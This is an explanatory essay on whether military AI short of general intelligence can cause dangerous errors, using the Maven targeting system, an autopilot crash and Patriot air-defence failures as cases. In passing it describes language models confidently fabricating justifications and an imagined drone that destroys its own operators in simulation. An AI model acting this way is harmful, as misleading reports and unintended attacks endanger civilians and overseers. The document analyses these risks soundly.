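# Can AI short of general intelligence cause dangerous errors in military decisions?

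## Where AI enters a military decision

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to handle information. Software searches satellite images for vehicles, combines reports from many sensors on one map, suggests which targets to strike and with what weapon, and drafts plans for staff officers to revise. In most of these uses, a person makes the final decision. The software can do this work without matching human intelligence, and people disagree about whether that makes it safe. Some regard it as a tool that only carries out human instructions, while others expect it to make mistakes that people will act on.

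### Kinds of AI

Narrow AI is built for one task or a small set of tasks, such as spotting vehicles in images. AlphaGo, a standard example, beat the world's best players of the board game Go. It plays better than at least 99% of skilled adults but can do nothing else. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system after even a small change in context before it works as well as it did.

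Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and non-general AI is any AI short of that. Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) criticizes how often people use the term as shorthand for any highly capable system.

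Language models don't fit neatly into the division between narrow and general AI. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text, and it can summarise, advise and plan in words. Its basic training is a single task, predicting the next word, yet the finished model will attempt almost any task a user types. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separates breadth from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the narrow/general pair with five levels of generality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts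 that term, includes language models under it, and excludes self-driving cars as narrow.

Researchers and executives disagree about whether the best models of late 2026 are AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI was here, while researchers such as Joscha Bach held that today's machines do not yet qualify. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither executive named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. The software that finds trucks in drone video is non-general AI on either view. So are language models on Bach's view, but Huang's view excludes the newest ones.

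How a system produces its output matters more for military errors than how broad its abilities are. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military system often doesn't apply to another, and they urge everyone to name the system they mean. Most of the software involved belongs to one of three families.

Fixed-rule automation follows conditions that programmers wrote in advance, such as classifying a radar object as a missile if it has a certain speed and course. Military decision aids of the 1970s relied on intricate decision trees built from such rules. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes that such a program always gives the same output for the same input. People can therefore predict and explain what it does, but it is of limited use where nobody could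 specify the relevant conditions beforehand. Definitions of AI that require learning from data, including the one Wood and colleagues adopt, exclude these programs. Their record is still relevant because operators had to decide whether to trust the output, as they do with newer software.

Trained recognition and scoring models derive their rules from examples that engineers supply, such as labelled images. A recognition model identifies a missile by how closely an object resembles the things labelled "missile" in its training data, so its output is a degree of match. A scoring model similarly ranks people or places by their resemblance to known cases. Because nobody wrote these rules, engineers can't simply read them to learn where they fail. The ICRC says that these systems are more prone than rule-based ones to fail in unpredictable ways, including ways that no test could have anticipated.

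Language models, the remaining family, produce text such as summaries, answers, or plans with reasons attached. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns that these models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications. Their mistakes may therefore come with persuasive arguments, unlike a recognition model's box around the wrong object.

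Real products combine the families. MetaConstellation, a data platform from the US company Palantir, uses recognition models to find objects in imagery and language software to search text. It also sends alerts when user-set conditions are met and accepts questions in plain English. When such a product gives a bad answer, finding the faulty part may take some work.

### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps in which a military finds a possible target, then checks, approves, strikes and assesses it. National doctrines divide the cycle differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several published doctrines into four phases in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

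The cycle begins with deciding what the attacks should achieve. Software plays little direct part in this decision. Blanchard and Bruun describe its use here as more an aspiration than a reality, though wargames that use AI may influence the goals indirectly.

In the second phase, staff identify targets, put them on lists and choose the means of attack. They draw on a target database, the official record of each site, its function and when someone last checked it. Much of the advice from software comes in this phase. A scoring model may nominate a man as a target because his daily movements correlate with those of people already under suspicion. One US startup has advertised a chatbot that helps choose a munition for a given target. Software can also help protect civilians by mapping water, power and other critical infrastructure, so that planners can better estimate the harm an attack would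 cause them.

In the next phase, execution, forces locate and attack the target, and software helps them track it. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone data to alert operators when a person already chosen as a target arrives at a particular place. Other programs compare the weapons within reach. In the last phase, assessment, software helps estimate the damage and write the reports on which the next round of targeting may depend.

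These phases overlap, and later ones can feed back into earlier ones. A strike happens during execution, but the decision behind it may have begun much earlier, which complicates any claim that "a human decides". The officer who approves an attack chooses from the candidate targets left after earlier filtering. If a program ranked a thousand sites and an analyst had time to review only the top fifty, the program helped determine which sites the officer never saw.

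### Systems that advise and weapons that fire

A decision support system is software that gathers or ranks information, or recommends actions, and leaves the decision to a person. Its output may describe ("this vehicle is an armoured fighting vehicle"), predict, or prescribe. In an ICRC example of a prescriptive output, a system reports 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends striking it with long-range artillery. In practice this is very different from a description, because the recommendation already combines several judgements, and the user may be left only to approve or reject it.

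An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase, whereas decision support can be used in any phase. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter (a false positive), it attacks unless something stops it. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the identification and acts on it, as Blanchard and Bruun explain.

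The line between decision support and autonomous weapons depends partly on settings. The US Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself, so the same equipment can be either. Newer decision-support software can also come close to being an autonomous weapon. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported that parts of Palantir's platform can be automated to the point where a person approves the target and the software makes every connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet. A Palantir representative also described a message going straight to an aircraft's fire control computer, so that the pilot had only to confirm by releasing the missile. A human remains in the loop because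 a person must approve the use of force, but that person does very little else.

Governments have nonetheless given decision support far less attention than autonomous weapons. This is partly because states have debated autonomous weapons for years in a dedicated group of experts under a United Nations weapons convention in Geneva, and partly because a machine that kills on its own is an easy danger to imagine. Advisory software drew similar attention only after reports of its use in Gaza and Ukraine. In June 2025, a separate international process for it was still only one of the options that Blanchard and Bruun put to governments.

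The law is another possible explanation for the lighter treatment of this software. International humanitarian law, the rules on the conduct of war, places its duties on people. The ICRC insists that humans must judge whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and that no one can transfer this responsibility to a program. If a commander already carries the duty, the software can look like ordinary office equipment. It is also hard to define in a treaty, because the same tools are used for supply and planning. But lighter treatment makes sense only if the person who acts on the software's advice is a real safeguard, and the ICRC is wary of assuming this, especially for tools that recommend actions.

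### The Maven Smart System

The best documented decision support system in current use is the US military's Maven Smart System. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir then took over as the main contractor. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after a war with Iran in which US forces used the system to help strike thousands of targets.

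Maven is easiest to understand as a layer on top of other systems, or "essentially an overlay", as one analyst told Al-Monitor (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives the fullest public account. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data, including drone video, satellite and ground radar, intercepted signals and documents. The number has since grown. Before Maven, analysts consulted many disconnected systems, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, recalls that his people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

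A Maven user sees a map on which recognition models have drawn a yellow box around each object in the incoming imagery that may be a target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a box, and the system ranks the nearby aircraft or other weapons and shows the distance, fuel and time to strike for each. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven also generated courses of action for US strike units, covering the direction of attack and the munitions.

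Language models were added later. Analysts use them to ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and get help interpreting an enemy's intentions. Anthropic's model Claude has been used for this, but in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the terms of use, and the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude. A single screen may therefore combine a label from a recognition model, a ranking from an algorithm and a summary from a language model, each of which can be wrong in a different way.

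People approve at two points. Analysts review and validate the models' labels, and an authorised user orders the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, stated the official position in March 2026, as quoted by CSET: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI can cut some work from hours or days to seconds. The two statements are compatible, but that speed can leave people less time to check what they approve. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. A demonstration can show that a person is able to check each step, but not how carefully people check when targets come quickly in a real war.

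### What counts as a dangerous error

Four kinds of error can enter such a decision. The simplest is wrong identification, in which the system or its user mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one or misses a real threat. One common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. CSET lists distribution shift among the main limits of decision support and notes that combat data is scarce.

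Wrong data is a separate problem because it can produce a false result even when every program works as designed. If a building is recorded as a barracks but has since become something else, a perfect recognition model will still find it and a perfect planner will choose the right bomb to destroy it. Press reports attribute the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to outdated intelligence of this sort.

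Errors of timing occur when a decision relies on facts that are no longer true, for example because the target has left the house or a family has come home. Speed can make these errors less likely by getting fresh information to a commander sooner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Central Command reportedly used Maven to do in minutes what once took hours or days. But speed can also make these errors more likely, and the ICRC points out that armies have reduced civilian casualties by deliberately slowing down, a practice soldiers call tactical patience.

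Finally, wrong advice is a bad recommendation based on correct facts, such as the wrong weapon, an unnecessary attack, or a misreading of the enemy's intentions. CSET separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. A program can calculate where a shell will land, but no such formula predicts what the enemy will do, and more computing power does not remove that uncertainty. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) accordingly distinguishes software that helps commanders see the battlefield from language-model planners, which change the options commanders consider. One such planner is Thunderforge, a Pentagon prototype for joint planning and wargaming.

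One error can lead to another, a pattern the ICRC calls cascading errors. For example, a mistaken label becomes an entry on a list, and that entry becomes a recommendation. At each step, the uncertainty from earlier steps is harder to see.

An error in military software is dangerous, in the sense used here, when nobody can undo the result, when many lives depend on it, or when it may push two states towards war or a wider war. A false warning of attack may do the last of these even if it kills nobody directly and a government believes it for only ten minutes. Most errors are less serious. CSET describes how decision support could speed up the resupply of ammunition and shorten the 72-hour cycle in which US planners schedule air missions, and a mistake in either would usually waste time, fuel or money.

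## The argument that AI without independent thought poses little risk

Some people doubt that today's military software can cause errors this serious, because it has no independent thought. It computes an output from what people supplied, and forms no aims or decisions of its own. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Current AI forms no goals of its own.
2. It acts only on human input.
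3. Humans keep the decision to use force.
4. So it poses little risk.

Writers rarely defend the whole argument. Most argue for one or two of its premises to calm a different fear, that machines will rebel, but readers can easily come away reassured about military AI in general.

### Who makes the argument

Alex Hollings, a writer and Marine veteran, makes this argument about military AI in Sandboxx's 2023 article *Why today’s military AI isn’t capable of ‘going rogue’*. It appeared soon after a story spread about an Air Force drone that had supposedly turned on its own operator in a test. The colonel whose remarks started the story said that it never happened. Hollings imagines a robot arm that has to pick the red marbles out of a bucket, but picks a few blue ones as well as all the red ones. Nobody would accuse the arm of going rogue, and its builders would look for a fault in the camera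 or the code. He then imagines the same software in a drone that hunts anti-aircraft missile sites. In a simulation, it destroys every enemy site, and also the friendly site where its operators sit. Hollings considers this the same kind of error as picking the blue marbles. He regards AI systems as "extremely complex calculators" that cannot make decisions beyond the data people feed them.

Others defend the first premise on broader grounds. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) writes that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He is discussing human extinction in that passage rather than targeting. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs AMI Labs, told a conference in India in February 2026 that machines will desire domination only "if we hardwire it into them". According to ThePrint's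 *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he also dismissed the idea that today's language models pose any real threat.

Soldiers and officials tend to defend the third premise. Matthew Fecteau, a US Army lieutenant colonel who works with AI, writes in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that "no systems make decisions independently". He points to Army doctrine, which makes the commander the final authority on targets. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it. A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software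 itself". Some people extend the premise to nuclear weapons and argue that no leader would let a machine decide on a launch.

The argument is most convincing when it compares a faulty tool with a machine whose aims conflict with its owners'. Such a machine would have a reason to hide its mistakes and resist correction, but a faulty tool has none, so engineers can look for the fault and repair it, and an operator can switch the tool off. Armed forces already manage dangerous equipment by testing it, training its users and investigating accidents. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, thinks that this experience could even make them better than companies at managing the risks of AI. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), a former Navy intelligence officer makes the related point that some organisations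 can make up for weak technology. And because a person must approve each strike, that person would have to miss a fault before it could kill anyone. On this view, AI adds little to the risks that armies already run.

Defenders can add that critics exaggerate the risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) argues that some alarming tests of language models took place under conditions unlike careful real-world use. But it also says that vendors overlook the models' tendency to invent facts, and it doubts that the Pentagon has enough clean data for some of the products on offer.

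### What the argument gets right

A system without goals of its own cannot choose to turn on its users. If military AI has no such goals, planners do not need to prepare for a targeting program that deliberately disobeys orders.

Hollings's marble analogy also helps investigators after a drone has hit its own side, because it directs them to the sensor, the data and the instructions. People who suspect malice will look in the wrong place. He blames the confusion on the ELIZA effect, the tendency to see a mind in software. The effect is named after a 1960s chatbot that did little more than turn users' statements into questions. Users still told it deeply personal things, which surprised the man who had built it.

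But a machine can do a great deal unsupervised without independent thought. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, notes that philosophers use "autonomy" to mean free will and moral agency, while roboticists mean only that a machine can attack targets unaided. Landmines are dangerous even though they have autonomy only in something like the second sense. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force officer, told Task & Purpose that a mine, once in place, "cannot distinguish friend from foe" and is hard to control or recall.

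### The missing premise

The premises are about what a machine wants and who gives the order, but the conclusion is about how much harm is likely. The conclusion follows only if serious harm requires a machine that intends it. An ordinary instrument fault is enough to test that assumption.

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was descending towards Amsterdam on automatic pilot. At 1,950 feet, according to an early statement from the Dutch Safety Board, the left radio altimeter suddenly showed minus 8 feet and passed that reading to the automatic pilot. According to the Board's final report (Dutch Safety Board, 2010), the autothrottle, which controls engine power, then cut the thrust as if the aircraft had reached the last phase of its approach. The aircraft crashed just short of the runway, killing nine people and injuring 120.

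All three premises held on that flight. Neither the altimeter nor the autothrottle had goals, the autothrottle responded to a reading as its designers had specified, and a trained crew was in charge. People can therefore die even when all three premises are true, so the missing premise is false.

A defender of the argument could fairly put some of the blame on the crew. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the final report found "a convergence of circumstances". Air traffic controllers had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway, and the pilots neglected or dismissed signs that they should abandon the landing. But the third premise is reassuring only if the people in charge catch faults like this one, and here they did not catch it in time.

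One crash does not make automatic pilots a great danger, since airliners use them every day and very few crash. But this argument relies on a safety record. Making the same argument about targeting software would require a similar record, and showing that the software has no goals would not be enough.

Hollings himself accepts that AI without independent thought can be dangerous. In the Sandboxx article, he allows that armed AI systems could kill in ways their operators never intended if they were built without proper forethought and testing. He writes that AI "can already pose a serious risk to human life" if people use it irresponsibly. He denies only that the machine would have chosen to kill, and places the fault in its development, programming and testing. That changes the explanation for the deaths but not their number. On a real mission, his imaginary drone would kill its operators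 whether the cause was rebellion or faulty programming. He also cites a report to Congress which found that AI systems "can fail with small modifications to inputs". He takes this as a sign of how far they are from thinking, but it is equally a reason to expect errors.

Readers of the article's reprint in The National Interest, *Don't Tell Hollywood* (2023), could easily miss these concessions. Its heading, "You Have Little to Fear from a Rogue AI", accurately reflects Hollings's main point but is easy to mistake for a broader claim.

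### Whether humans keep the decision

If AI can cause harm without intending to, the argument depends mostly on its third premise. Unintended harm would be rare if people reliably caught the machine's errors before acting. Experiments and experience can show how well they do so, but the premise has a more basic weakness, which is that it describes a policy that governments can change and that may not match practice.

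The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but CNN notes that "appropriate" is open to interpretation. In July 2026, three members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced a bill that would legally require human oversight of lethal AI-enabled weapons. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. There would be little need for such a bill if the technology itself ensured human control. Other governments may not require such oversight. Ross Coffman, a retired US general, told Task & Purpose that America's adversaries are developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically, though he is not a neutral source on their plans.

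Outsiders also have trouble checking whether the policy is followed. During the Iran war, House Armed Services Committee chair Mike Rogers was asked whether a person always approves strikes. He answered, "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

Even when a person approves every strike, software may already have narrowed the choice, as in the example of the thousand ranked sites. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes AI systems that determine which data count as valuable and how options reach commanders. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

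### Agents that plan long tasks

Language-model agents weaken the first two premises as well. An agent is a language model that can operate other software and work through a long task by itself. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that armed forces will adopt agents over the next few years, for work that ranges from logistics to offensive cyberoperations. If an officer tells an agent to keep a brigade supplied for a month, the agent has to break the job into smaller aims, and the officer may have chosen none of them. A sceptic can still say that the agent has no goals "of its own", since these aims need not involve anything like desire, but a badly chosen aim can do damage either way. The second premise holds for the officer's instruction but is less informative about what follows, because one instruction can set off hundreds of actions,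 and much of the later input comes from files, other programs and the agent's own earlier output. LeCun's objection, in ThePrint's report, that language models can only predict one word after another does little to rule out harm here, since those words may be commands that other software carries out. Hollings's description of AI as confined to narrowly defined tasks was more accurate in 2023 than it is now, though it still fits the recognition models that find vehicles in drone video.

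### The reply and its two halves

Critics of the argument reply that human decision-makers make mistakes, and that a system which depends on them can pass on or enlarge those mistakes. Human error alone does not show that AI is dangerous, because people bombed the wrong buildings long before they had AI. The critics also need the second claim, which they can support with the sceptics' own premises. Hollings writes that "the output is only as good as the initial input". That dependence is reassuring when the input is good, but it also means that a human mistake in the input carries through to the result.

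Software can pass on an error without malfunctioning. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer made with the AI Now Institute, notes that faulty sensors and mislabelled data can make decision support less reliable. Fecteau, who defends the human role in AI-assisted targeting, agrees that stale or incomplete data will show up in the output. He thinks flawed intelligence, and probably not AI, was to blame for the strike on the school in Minab. Critics can accept that explanation because their claim is that software can pass on a mistake it did not make.

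Software enlarges an error mainly by repeating it. An analyst who misreads one photograph gets one building wrong. If the same analyst writes a wrong rule into a program, the program may make the mistake wherever the rule applies. Striking more targets in the same time also increases the number of errors. According to Task & Purpose, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, stated in a sworn declaration that US forces in Iran used AI to help strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes. If, hypothetically, one target record in a hundred were wrong, a force that struck 200 targets in four days would hit 2 wrong sites, and a force that struck 2,000 would hit 20.

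The rate itself could also rise. Fecteau warns in Global Security Review that recommendations can carry an "aura of probabilistic certainty", so reviewers gradually come to agree with the model when they should challenge it. Kahn thinks the phrase "human-in-the-loop" gives people a false sense of security.

The reply supports the conclusion that AI without independent thought can contribute to dangerous errors. It doesn't establish that such errors are common, or that an armed force without AI would make fewer of them.

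### Human error as a case for AI

That limit matters because "humans err too" is also one of the main arguments for military AI. In Arkin's words, "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". Soldiers are afraid or want revenge, and under stress they tend to fit new information to what they already believe. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so its designers can make it hold fire when it is unsure of a target. Arkin's test is whether robots would obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, even if imperfectly. He thinks they eventually could, "but not soon and not easily". His own prototype had run only in simulation. Arkin (2015) supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until someone could show that they save civilian lives.

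The investor Marc Andreessen predicts that AI advisers will dramatically reduce wartime deaths, because wars are full of terrible decisions by "very limited human leaders" under pressure. Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, objects that governments at war often kill many people on purpose, and better advice could help them do it. *No Man Left Behind* (Penny, Oliver and Chen, 2026), written by three members of Andreessen's firm, which invests in defence companies, imagines the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima with future technology. In the real battle, Marines died because American commanders wrongly believed that their bombardment had destroyed most of the Japanese defences. The paper claims that its hypothetical AI targeting system "cannot make the same error", because it requires confirmation before it marks a target as destroyed. But the confirmation would have to come from sensors,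 which can mistake a silent gun for a wrecked one.

Aircraft carrier launches provide better evidence. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter, the pilot is told to keep their hands off the control stick. Kahn explains that the flight computer sets the correct angle and that manual correction makes a crash more likely. The computer is more reliable than an elite pilot at this task. But a launch is a well-understood physical problem, and the navy can see at once whether the computer got it right. Neither is generally true of deciding whether the people in a building are fighters.

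This use of human error is in tension with the third premise. The claim that AI is safe because humans keep the decision relies on people to prevent errors, but Arkin treats them as a source of danger. Both can be right if people and software make different mistakes and each catches the other's. But if an officer checks a program's recommendation against the same outdated record that the program used, the check adds almost no protection. The House bill's requirement for a non-AI source would reduce this problem only if that source were independent of the data the program used.

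Evidence could help decide whether human error is a reason to use military AI or a reason for caution. Researchers would need to compare people working alone with people using AI, on the same cases and under the same time pressure, where the right answer is known. They would also need to count missed threats as well as wrongful attacks, and record which errors people would have avoided without the software. Fewer serious mistakes by the assisted teams would support using AI, while caution would be justified if those teams mostly repeated bad input or accepted wrong advice that they would otherwise have rejected. Error rates alone would not be enough, since a force with a lower rate may still harm more people if it strikes far more targets. A good average would also settle very little about rare disasters such as a mistaken nuclear launch, because a single failure could outweigh every success.

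## Air defence systems that follow fixed rules

Air defence is a good test of the sceptical argument because nobody disputes that its machines cannot think for themselves. The programs that guide missiles against aircraft and other missiles follow fixed rules, and a trained crew operates them. Armed forces have used these systems in combat for decades, and official investigators have examined several of their worst failures in detail. The failures described here killed almost 500 people, most of them airline passengers.

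### From radar echo to launch

A radar sends out pulses, and each echo from an object in the air gives the object's position. The computer joins successive positions into a track, which shows the object's speed, height and direction. To follow a fast object, the computer predicts where it will be at the next pulse and processes only the echoes from the range gate, a small region around that point.

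The computer then compares the track with stored criteria. For example, a fast object descending towards the battery may meet the criteria for a missile. The system also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which it sends a radio signal and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. A correct military code marks the aircraft as a friend. If there is no answer, the aircraft could be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder.

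In automatic mode, the Patriot system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces this mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly jets and airliners also fly. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot, calls its rules "brittle" there because they handle unusual or ambiguous situations badly.

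An error can therefore come from a bad rule, false input, a display that hides or scatters the important facts, or a crew that misreads the information it has. Most cases below involve more than one of these.

### The clock fault at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire at the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit by GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, traced the failure to a rounding error.

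Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew started the computer. To predict where a Scud would appear next, the program converted this count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. In binary, the digits of one tenth (0.000110011…) go on for ever, as the digits of one third do in decimal. The computer, a 1970s design, could hold only 24 binary digits, so it cut off the rest and used a number slightly smaller than one tenth.

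The audit's figures imply a loss of about 0.0000000954 seconds for each tenth of a second on the clock. That is far too little to notice, but it accumulates. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second, and 3.6 million times 0.0000000954 is about 0.343 seconds. The auditors calculated the growing error as follows:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
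|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The audit's figures for the shift and the Scud's speed are not quite consistent. The shift is the clock error multiplied by the target's speed, so a shift of 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. But the audit's text gives the Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would produce a shift of about 575 metres.

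The discrepancy doesn't affect the explanation. Army officials told the auditors that Patriot could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 percent, which would happen after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. By the audit's figures, a shift of 55 metres was 20 percent of the gate, so the gate was about 275 metres across. It had moved two and a half times that distance, so the computer was searching for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky.

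The rule for converting time failed. It had been good enough for what the system was designed to do, which was to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe from sites that a battery would occupy for only a few hours. After four hours, the fault moves the gate by only about 9 metres for an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles per hour. But the Army used the system for days at a time against targets more than twice as fast. Trained models have a similar weakness, called distribution shift.

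People had several chances to prevent the deaths. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February their data showed the 20 percent shift after eight hours of running. US commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The Army released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it didn't specify how long, because officials assumed nobody would run a battery that long. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the error to zero.

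The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day late. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), it had been in Saudi Arabia since 24 February. The dates are compatible because the tape still had to travel to the battery.

This failure also shows a limit of human approval. Requiring a person to approve each launch can prevent a wrong one, but it helps little when the software has lost the target and proposes no launch.

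### Allied aircraft shot down in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computers in Patriot missile batteries wrongly classified two allied jets as missiles. The batteries shot down both jets, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. The system sent an IFF signal and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry, which attributed the accident to several causes.

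One problem was that the battery's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a descending jet met them. They covered the many types in use around the world, when they could have covered only those that Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had also probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. A second type of IFF code might still have identified the jet, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery's equipment. The crew also knew little about what else was in the air, because the battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without full links to its headquarters, not that a computer was in charge.

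The crew did what the Army had taught them. The board found that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had received little training on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

US Central Command officials gave a narrower explanation, attributing the misidentification to the failure of the jet's transponder (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British account is more convincing, because a failed transponder was dangerous only when combined with criteria that a friendly jet could meet.

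After the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before any missile was fired. In Hawley's account, radar interference on 2 April produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the software would fire once a launcher was ready, and he either didn't know this or forgot it. The interceptor, which used its own seeker for the last part of its flight, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

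Central Command's published summary differs from Hawley's account on whether anyone meant to fire. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile, and each report made the others "increasingly confident". The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated launch procedures, though the summary did not explain how. Hawley's account is more specific about the mechanism, and he studied the shootdowns for the Army, but the summary is the official finding. If the summary is right, the stations' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they all used the same kind of system and could all make the same mistake.

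Despite these shootdowns, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It found that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces.

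Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same war, and Patriot mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 flights. Those two aircraft were also 18 percent of the eleven targets Patriot engaged. The two rates differ so much because of the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything examined. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very rare mistake about friendly aircraft produced a large share of the engagements.

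The board concluded that Patriot's "largely automatic" operation suited a heavy missile attack but not these crowded skies, and it recommended giving operators more control. It also wrote that it "remains puzzled" why nobody had fixed the military IFF system, even though exercises had shown that it performed poorly. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) had already advised crews to run Patriot manually. Manual control can also lead to errors. In a third incident that the board examined, the pilot of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

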